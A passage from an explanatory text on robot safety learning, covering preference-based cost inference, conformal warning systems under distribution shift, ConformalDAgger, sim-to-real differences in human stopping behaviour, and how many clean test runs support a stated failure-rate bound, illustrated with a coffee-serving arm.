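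The physical robot experiments so far in this section tuned two to four settings. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), Menn, Kober and colleagues explain that existing methods search the whole range of settings, which becomes inefficient as the number of settings grows. Their new methods search near the best settings found so far. The new methods did better on difficult problems with many settings, while the older ones remained competitive on smoother and smaller problems. Staying near good settings should also mean fewer bad trials, but the tests used artificial functions and standard reinforcement learning tasks rather than a physical robot.

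### Why a correct ranking can underestimate danger

Rankings can also train a neural network that assigns a cost to every state and action. This takes thousands of answers, so most of the research has stayed in simulation. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the Bradley-Terry model is poorly suited to the task because it learns the order of runs, while meeting a cost budget depends on their average cost.

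Suppose a robot's budget is an average of 20 drops of spilled coffee per run, and five runs spill 5, 10, 15, 20 and 100 drops. The average is 30, so the robot exceeds its budget. A model that estimates 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 drops matches every ranking and every safe/unsafe label, because it orders the runs correctly and puts only the last one above 20. But the average of its estimates is 15, so the robot seems to be within budget.

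Li and colleagues expect this error to be common because accidents tend to lead to more accidents. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another, so a few runs have very high costs. Their method, PbCRL, trains on rankings and labels together. It treats a "safe" label as a preference for that run over an imaginary run exactly at the limit. The estimated cost $\hat C$ of that imaginary run is 0, so positive costs mean "unsafe". PbCRL then adds a *dead zone* of width $\delta$ (a different quantity from the legs' error):

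$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat C - \delta)}}.$$

Without a dead zone, a run with a cost of 2 is 88% likely to be unsafe. With a $\delta$ of 1, a run needs a cost of 3 to reach the same probability, so training pushes the costs of unsafe runs up.

The table shows the true average cost per run on three navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium. The second column gives the limit, or budget, for each task, and the third gives results for a method that knows the true cost.

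| Task | Limit | True cost known | Bradley-Terry | PbCRL | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

The Bradley-Terry version exceeded every limit, even though its estimated costs were within the limits or close to them. RLSF, which learns costs from labels, stayed well below the limits but did little of the task. On Goal, it earned a reward of 5.8, compared with 23.4 for PbCRL. Li and colleagues attribute this to labelling whole runs, which makes RLSF overestimate the cost.

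On Button, the Bradley-Terry version was slightly more accurate than PbCRL at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, at 82% against 80%, but exceeded the limit by about 11. A team that checks a learned cost only against new labels could therefore approve one that allows too many accidents.

The dead zone is a rough correction, since it raises the cost of unsafe runs without measuring how bad they were. Li and colleagues prove that unsafe runs get higher costs with the dead zone than without it, but not that the higher costs are correct. During training, PbCRL adjusts $\delta$ until the share of runs it considers unsafe matches the share of "unsafe" labels. This doesn't determine severity either, because a run that spills 25 drops and one that spills 100 get the same label. In tests with a fixed $\delta$, a value of 1 worked better than 0.1 or 2, but the comparison required the true costs.

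PbCRL also needs a lot of feedback. Each navigation task used 20,000 queries, and a program with access to the true cost answered them without mistakes. A person who took 30 seconds to watch and answer each query would need about 167 hours per task. The final policy on Goal still averaged 18.5 collisions per run, which is within the budget but would be unacceptable for a real arm near someone's face.

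*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) introduces PreSa, a method that trains a policy directly from rankings and safe/unsafe labels on recorded behaviour, without learning a cost function. Its tests include feedback from real people. Skipping the cost function removes one source of error, but it leaves no separate limit that an engineer could inspect or put in a safety filter.

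### Asking how much worse a run was

People can report severity if someone asks for it. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and say how large the gaps between the groups are. Their model subtracts a margin $m$ from the reward of the preferred run:

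$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A - m}}{e^{r_A - m} + e^{r_B}}.$$

With a margin of 2, the rewards must differ by 4 instead of 2 to give a probability of 88%, so training pushes the groups' rewards further apart. Sorting runs into groups is also quicker than comparing every pair. In one test, sorting 180 runs into three groups of 60 took 180 decisions and produced 10,800 comparisons.

In that test, a simulated point had to reach a goal without crossing two forbidden areas, which carried penalties of 10 and 100. The person said the gap between bad and very bad runs was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. The estimated penalties came much closer to the true values once the margins reflected this. For the coffee arm, such feedback could distinguish spilling a few drops on the table from splashing someone's face.

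The method needs to know the task reward in advance, and all the tests were in simulation. It also learns penalties rather than a limit, so even a large penalty doesn't rule out a violation.

### Rankings from people with different aims

When many people rank a robot's runs, their rankings reflect personal taste as well as safety. One person may want the coffee quickly and another may want a quiet arm, while both object to a cup swinging past their face. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover the safety preferences everyone shares. They assume each person's reward has a personal part and a shared penalty $K$ for every unsafe step.

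If the penalty is large enough, everybody ranks every safe run above every unsafe one, and a single model trained on unlimited rankings does the same. For runs of $L$ steps, "large enough" means

$$K > 2L \max|r_{\text{user}}|,$$

where $r_{\text{user}}$ is the personal reward per step. If a run has 100 steps and the personal reward is at most 1 point per step, one unsafe step must cost more than 200 points. No gain in speed or comfort over the whole run could then make up for it. Someone who would accept an occasional near miss for faster coffee doesn't fit this assumption.

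The model also learns the majority's preferences. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the rankings, the model orders all runs as that group would. The required share is between half and nearly all, depending on how the group ranks the runs that people disagree about. If most people want fast deliveries, adding the learned reward to a new task would make the arm hurry even when the task is to pour slowly.

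Lin and Brown therefore reuse behaviours instead of the reward. A network groups rankings that reflect similar preferences and learns a behaviour, or *skill*, from each group. For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each moment. The rankings in every group favour avoiding unsafe steps, so every skill should avoid them too. The second policy then needs only the reward for the new task. The safety proof assumes that the robot has learned each skill perfectly, and the bound on violations grows as the skills get worse.

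On six simulated tasks, the two versions of this method had 2% and 3% of the safety cost of a robot that ignored safety. They earned 92% and 93% of the task reward of a method that knew the true limit. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weight gave 5% of the cost and 82% of the reward. When one group supplied ten times as many rankings as the others, the skill method's average results changed by less than 0.02 on the same scales, while the results from adding the rewards became clearly worse.

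A program generated all these rankings from known rewards. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the answers at random, the robot broke the safety limits more often, but its task reward hardly changed. A team that monitored only task performance would therefore not notice unreliable safety feedback.

People may also disagree about what is safe, as they did in Yang and colleagues' coffee study. If most rankings came from people comfortable with a cup 15 centimetres away, someone who needed 40 centimetres would count as having an unusual preference, and the arm could treat their limit as optional.

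## Testing the learned limit on the robot and stating what it guarantees

A robot that learned its limit in simulation can break it in the real world because of the sim-to-real gap. The real robot may move differently from the simulated one, its sensors may give different readings, and people may judge it differently from a robot on a screen. A team has to check all three differences before stating what the limit guarantees.

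### Differences in movement and sensing

A team can compare movement by sending the same commands to the simulated arm and the real one. Suppose the simulated coffee arm reacts to an automatic stop in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1.7 m/s², so it stops from 0.4 m/s in about 9 centimetres. If the real controller takes 0.2 seconds to react and the arm brakes at the same rate, it needs about 13 centimetres. A warning 10 centimetres from someone's hand then comes early enough in the simulator but too late on the robot.

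Sensor errors need a separate test, such as putting a dummy's hand at measured positions and comparing them with the camera's estimates. If the camera can be wrong by 3 centimetres, a robot arm that should stay 20 centimetres from a hand may pass 17 centimetres from it.

The 30 real flights by Feldman and colleagues tested movement more than sensing, because motion-capture cameras tracked the drone. A drone that located itself with its own camera would have had another source of error. An operator flew the drone to each starting point and landed it afterwards, so the learned limit was in use for only the 25 seconds in between.

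### Whether people stop a simulated robot at the same point

In *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024), students stopped an approaching robot at the distance they found most comfortable, both with a real robot and with a virtual one shown in the same room through a tablet. The difference between a student's average stopping distances for the two robots ranged from zero to almost a metre. The students pressed a button to stop the virtual robot but said "stop" to the real one, which may explain part of the difference.

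A statistical model then predicted the real distances from the virtual ones. It cut the error by 58% to 88% for the participants it was tested on, who included some with the largest differences between the two distances. A team might therefore be able to correct simulated stops if its labellers also stop the real robot a few times.

The direction of the correction is hard to predict. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) had a large warehouse vehicle drive around ten factory workers, both in reality and in virtual reality, while the workers squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened. On the closest pass, they held it for an average of 6.4 seconds in virtual reality and 3.8 seconds in reality. If people are more cautious in virtual reality, their stops there would make the unsafe region too large, which wastes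 time but doesn't endanger anyone. But ten people are too few to rely on, and their responses varied widely.

Other studies found little difference between people's responses to real robots and to robots shown in virtual reality or on a screen. *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023) compared a museum robot in all three settings and found no difference in people's trust or engagement. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites earlier work in which people responded to a video of an approaching robot much as they did to a real one.

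The task may matter. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, had 28 people guard computer servers with the help of patrol robots, half on a real campus and half in an on-screen replica. The two groups reported different workloads, and interviews suggested that they also used different strategies and trusted the robots differently.

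Reaction times can change too. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* describes research in which drivers switched between automated and manual control about 30% faster on the road than in a simulator. Nothing was urgent in those drives, so a team shouldn't assume its supervisors will also be faster in an emergency.

None of these studies had people stop runs that were about to cause harm, so a team still has to check its own labellers. Each labeller could judge the same 20 runs in the simulator and then beside the real arm, with an empty cup and a dummy in the chair. If a labeller stops the real arm 8 centimetres earlier on average than the simulated one, the team should move the learned boundary out by at least that much.

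Simulation is the right place to collect failures that would hurt someone, such as collisions, hot spills and late takeovers. It also works for comparing the general shape of two paths. Reaction times and hand-guided pushes have to come from the real robot, as does a sample of the stops and rankings that concern speed or distance, because a simulator can easily leave out something people react to. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had 41 people press a button to stop a real humanoid robot walking towards them, and 29 said the sound of its approach, which a silent video would leave out, affected when they pressed.

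### How a shift weakens a conformal guarantee

Feldman and colleagues' warning system has a bounded miss rate only if new failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Their coverage-loss theorem limits the damage when they don't:

$$\Pr(\text{new failure is inside the region}) \ge 1 - \epsilon - \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d - d^2).$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded failures, $\epsilon$ is the chosen miss rate and $d$ is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of old and new failures. This is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to the same region. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The paper prints the inequality reversed, but its proof establishes the lower bound on coverage written here.

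The last term comes from the argument behind conformal prediction, which considers swapping the new failure with an old one. If the two sources were identical, the swap would be undetectable. When the sources are a distance $d$ apart, each swapped state can be matched to a state from the other source with probability $1-d$, so both can be matched with probability $(1-d)^2$. The probability of detecting the swap is therefore at most $1-(1-d)^2 = 2d-d^2$. The fraction $N/(N+1)$ appears because the new failure can take any of $N+1$ places, one of which is its original place.

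Suppose a team has 25 recorded failures and a 5% miss rate. In the simulator, 60% of the coffee arm's failures involved someone's hand and 40% someone's face, but on the real arm the split is 50–50. If the failures within each type look the same as before, the distance is at most 0.1. The bound on misses is then

$$0.05 + \frac{25}{26}\,(0.2 - 0.01) \approx 0.233,$$

or about 23%, more than four times the original rate.

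The bound can be tighter because the region is already fixed when the new failure occurs. By the definition of $d$, no fixed region can lose more than $d$ of its coverage, so the miss rate is at most $\epsilon + d$, or 15% in this example.

| Distance $d$ | Theorem's bound on misses | Simpler bound, $\epsilon + d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 9% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 15% |
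| 0.2 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 55% |

In practice nobody knows $d$, and a handful of real failures is too few to estimate it, so the bounds are more useful for planning. A team that can tolerate 10% misses could set $\epsilon$ to 5% and then ask whether a shift of more than 0.05 is plausible. If it is, the team needs a lower $\epsilon$, which requires more recorded failures.

Leaving out measurements that are likely to change can also help. If the real arm fails in the same places as the simulated one but at different speeds, a region that uses only position keeps its coverage. But it doesn't distinguish slow approaches from fast ones, so it may give more false alarms.

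### A failure that was missing from the data

Feldman and colleagues tested the effect of a shift using a simulated drone in a room with pillars on both sides. They varied how often the drone started on each side, and this changed which pillars it hit. Each warning system used 25 recorded collisions and a chosen miss rate of 5%.

When a quarter or half of the recorded flights started on the upper side, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix of starting points in the test, so about six collisions on that side were enough. The theorem was far too pessimistic here, since it allows a miss rate of about 95% when a quarter of the data comes from the upper side and the test is entirely on that side.

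When all the recorded flights started on the lower side, the miss rate rose sharply as upper-side collisions became more common. If a quarter of new failures are of an unseen type and the system misses all of them, its total miss rate is about 29%, even if it still catches 95% of the familiar ones.

So the variety of failures in the data can matter more than their exact proportions. Before testing the coffee arm, a team could list the ways it might hurt someone and check that the labellers have seen several examples of each. If nobody has stopped the arm for pinching a finger against the table, the region probably doesn't cover that.

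### Why retraining the policy breaks the guarantee

Forbidding the region moved the simulated drone's collisions to places the region didn't cover, and retraining a policy can move its failures in the same way. If the old region covered 95% of the earlier failures and the retrained coffee arm never enters it, the distance between the two sets of failures is at least 0.95 and the bound on misses is 100%. The new policy may be much safer overall, but the old warning system no longer protects people from its remaining failures.

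The team has to collect new failures after each update, which gets harder as the robot improves. To guarantee a 5% miss rate, they need at least 19 failures. If the retrained arm fails once in 100 runs, finding 19 takes about 1,900 runs. Watching those runs in a simulator at 20 seconds each would take more than ten hours, and doing them on the real arm would also mean 19 accidents.

A check that takes less work can at least show when the old region has stopped working. Several new stops in a row that are unusually far from the recorded ones suggest that the robot, the labeller or the room has changed. Feldman and colleagues propose monitoring for this and starting a separate dataset when it happens.

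### ConformalDAgger

Another approach is to keep recalibrating while the robot works. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConformalDAgger, which handles an expert who gives only occasional feedback and may change their mind about how to do the task.

The robot puts an interval around each action it plans, and the interval should contain the expert's action most of the time. When the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks for help. After each step, its half-width $q$ changes by

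$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}(\text{err}_t - \alpha)\,\text{obs}_t.$$

Here $\text{obs}_t$ is 1 if the expert gave feedback and 0 otherwise, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval, $p_t$ is the chance of getting feedback, $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\gamma$ is the step size.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, $\gamma$ is 1 centimetre and the expert gives feedback on 20% of steps. Then $q$ grows by 4.5 centimetres if the expert's action is outside the interval and shrinks by 0.5 centimetres if it is inside. These changes cancel out when one action in ten falls outside. Dividing by $p_t$ multiplies each change by five, to make up for the steps without feedback.

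In a simulation, a robot arm had to put a cup where the expert wanted it, and the expert then chose a new place. ConformalDAgger immediately raised the share of steps with human feedback from about 20% to 60%. EnsembleDAgger, which triggers human feedback when several copies of the policy disagree, stayed near 30% because all the copies had learned the old goal. ConformalDAgger's error rate peaked at 40% and settled at about 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. When the robot's starting position changed instead of the expert's goal, the two methods did about equally well.

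The team also tested the method on a real arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. The expert first taught the arm to wipe in a straight line, then switched to a zigzag. The arm requested more help, and after retraining it made a clearer zigzag than it did with EnsembleDAgger.

The guarantee applies to the long run. With a fixed step size and feedback rate, the share of errors after $T$ steps differs from the target by at most

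$$\frac{B + \gamma/p}{\gamma T},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible error. If $B$ is 10 centimetres and the other numbers are as before, this is $15/T$. After 100 steps, up to 25% of the expert's actions could have been outside the interval instead of 10%. It takes 1,500 steps to get within one percentage point. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that real robot runs are finite.

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) states this kind of guarantee as an average over when feedback happens to arrive, and its bound weakens as feedback becomes rarer. They tested the method on locating devices inside buildings, not on robots.

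In the whiteboard experiment, the software prompted the expert at random on 20% of steps, so the feedback rate was known. A real supervisor is more likely to step in when the robot is wrong. An algorithm that assumed a constant 20% would overestimate how often the robot makes errors, and the robot would ask for help too often.

ConformalDAgger's interval covers the expert's action but doesn't measure harm. The coffee arm could be 2 centimetres from what the expert would do and still touch someone's face. ConformalDAgger is a good way to detect when a person's wishes have changed, but the arm still needs a separate safety limit.

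### What a number of clean runs proves

If a robot fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 30 clean runs, this gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate. A robot that fails more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The number of runs needed grows quickly as the bound gets stricter.

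| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At one minute per delivery, 2,995 clean runs would take about 50 hours. The team would also have to choose the number of runs beforehand, because these figures don't apply if it keeps testing until the results look good.

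The runs must be independent, too. If the repeated flights on each of Feldman and colleagues' six routes were so similar that each route counted as only one test, six tests without a failure would only put an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. The effective number of tests is probably between six and the total number of flights, because air currents and small control errors differ from flight to flight.

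Testing several policies makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A policy that fails in 10% of runs has about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. If a team tests five such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. The team should therefore test the policy it chooses again on new runs.

Clean runs also provide no evidence about how often a warning system misses failures. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them, the team needs 59 failures, with a timely warning for every one. The team can stage these failures with an empty cup and a dummy, but the result applies only to the kinds of failure it stages.

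### When labellers disagree

The guarantee also depends on whose stops the robot learned from. A single researcher labelled the drone flights, so a 5% miss rate would mean missing 5% of the failures that this researcher would have stopped.

The humanoid study shows how much people can differ in the distance they find comfortable. The robot walked towards a seated person at 0.4 m/s, and participants stopped it at the edge of what felt comfortable. With its arms down, the average stopping distance was about 64 centimetres, but the boundary that covered 80% of the stops was 88 centimetres. With its arms stretched forward, the average was 98 centimetres and the 80% boundary was 147. These distances were measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so the outstretched hands were much closer to the person.

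Changing the robot's behaviour can sometimes reduce the disagreement. At 1.1 metres, the robot had already crossed the stopping point in about 36% of cases with its arms outstretched, but in only 8% with its arms down. It could therefore lower its arms before coming closer. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang calculated this from the recorded stops and didn't test it on the robot.

They also treat these distances as separate from physical safety. Someone who feels comfortable with hot coffee 10 centimetres from their face can still get burned. An engineer should base the minimum distance on the arm's stopping distance and allow people's stops to increase it but never reduce it.

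Familiarity with a robot may affect what people report more than what they do. In *Safe Spot* (2024), people who had met a four-legged robot in person rated it slightly less safe than people who knew it only from videos, but showed no sign of keeping a different distance from it. A team that wants to know where people will stop a robot should therefore let them stop it instead of relying on a questionnaire.

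Combining everyone's stops can hide disagreement between labellers. Suppose one labeller supplies 80% of the stops and another supplies 20%. A region that misses 2.5% of the first person's stops and 40% of the second person's has an overall miss rate of 10%. It meets a 10% target but is unreliable for the second person. The team should report the miss rate for each labeller, and for physical dangers it should keep both people's regions.

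### What each method guarantees

The table compares the main methods covered so far. The last column gives a physical fact that can break the guarantee even when the software works as designed.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | The average cost stays within a budget | Correct labels for every state the robot reaches | A single spill can burn someone |
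| Control barrier function | The robot stays in the safe set | An accurate model, strong enough motors and commands that arrive on time | The brakes respond late |
| Feldman and colleagues' warning system | On average, at most a chosen share of failing runs give no warning | The same policy, labeller and conditions | The arm needs more distance to stop than the warning allows |
| Seo and colleagues' UNISafe | Few false alarms in familiar situations | New runs resemble the calibration runs | A slippery surface changes how the robot moves |
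| Xie and colleagues' corrections | An acceptable limit within a fixed number of corrections | The right features, and pushes that are early and roughly in the right direction | A person reacts too late |
| Cosner and colleagues' filter | The robot passes the limit by at most a known distance | Margins that cover errors in position and leg movement | The cameras misplace an obstacle by more than the margin |
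| ConformalDAgger | In the long run, the interval contains the expert's action at the chosen rate | A known chance of feedback at each step | Harm happens before the errors average out |
| HG-DAgger | No limit on violations | None | The person takes over too late |

A guarantee for one part of a system doesn't automatically extend to the whole robot. Seo and colleagues make this point about UNISafe, where conformal prediction calibrates the detector of unfamiliar situations but not the fallback policy that takes over. Suppose a warning system misses 5% of failures and the fallback doesn't prevent harm in 10% of the rest. Then 14.5% of all failures would still cause harm.

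### A safety statement for the coffee arm

A useful safety statement specifies the machine, the people and the conditions behind each figure. The example below uses invented results and assumes that a seated person's hands rest at least 40 centimetres from the arm's path.

> The arm serves one cup of coffee at a time to a seated adult at the test table, and a controller that the policy cannot change limits its speed to 0.25 m/s. With a full cup, the arm stops within 5 cm of an automatic stop signal. In 99 faults staged at random times, the supervisor's slowest total delay was 1.2 seconds, which corresponds to a stopping distance of 32 cm. Under the same conditions, the chance of a slower response to the next fault is at most 1%. The learned limit comes from labellers A and B, who stopped simulated runs of policy version 12 and then repeated a sample beside the real arm. The robot obeys both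 people's limits. In 59 staged failures with an empty cup and a dummy, the automatic warning stopped the arm before contact every time. With 95% confidence, the warning misses fewer than 5% of failures of the kinds tested. The arm also completed 299 varied deliveries of cold water without a spill or contact. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of deliveries under these conditions would end in either. The confidence that both the warning and delivery figures are correct is at least 90%. This statement does not cover children, standing people or anyone who reaches for the cup while it is moving. If the policy, cup, gripper, cameras, brakes or table layout changes, the statement no longer applies, and the team must repeat the affected tests before the arm serves hot coffee again.
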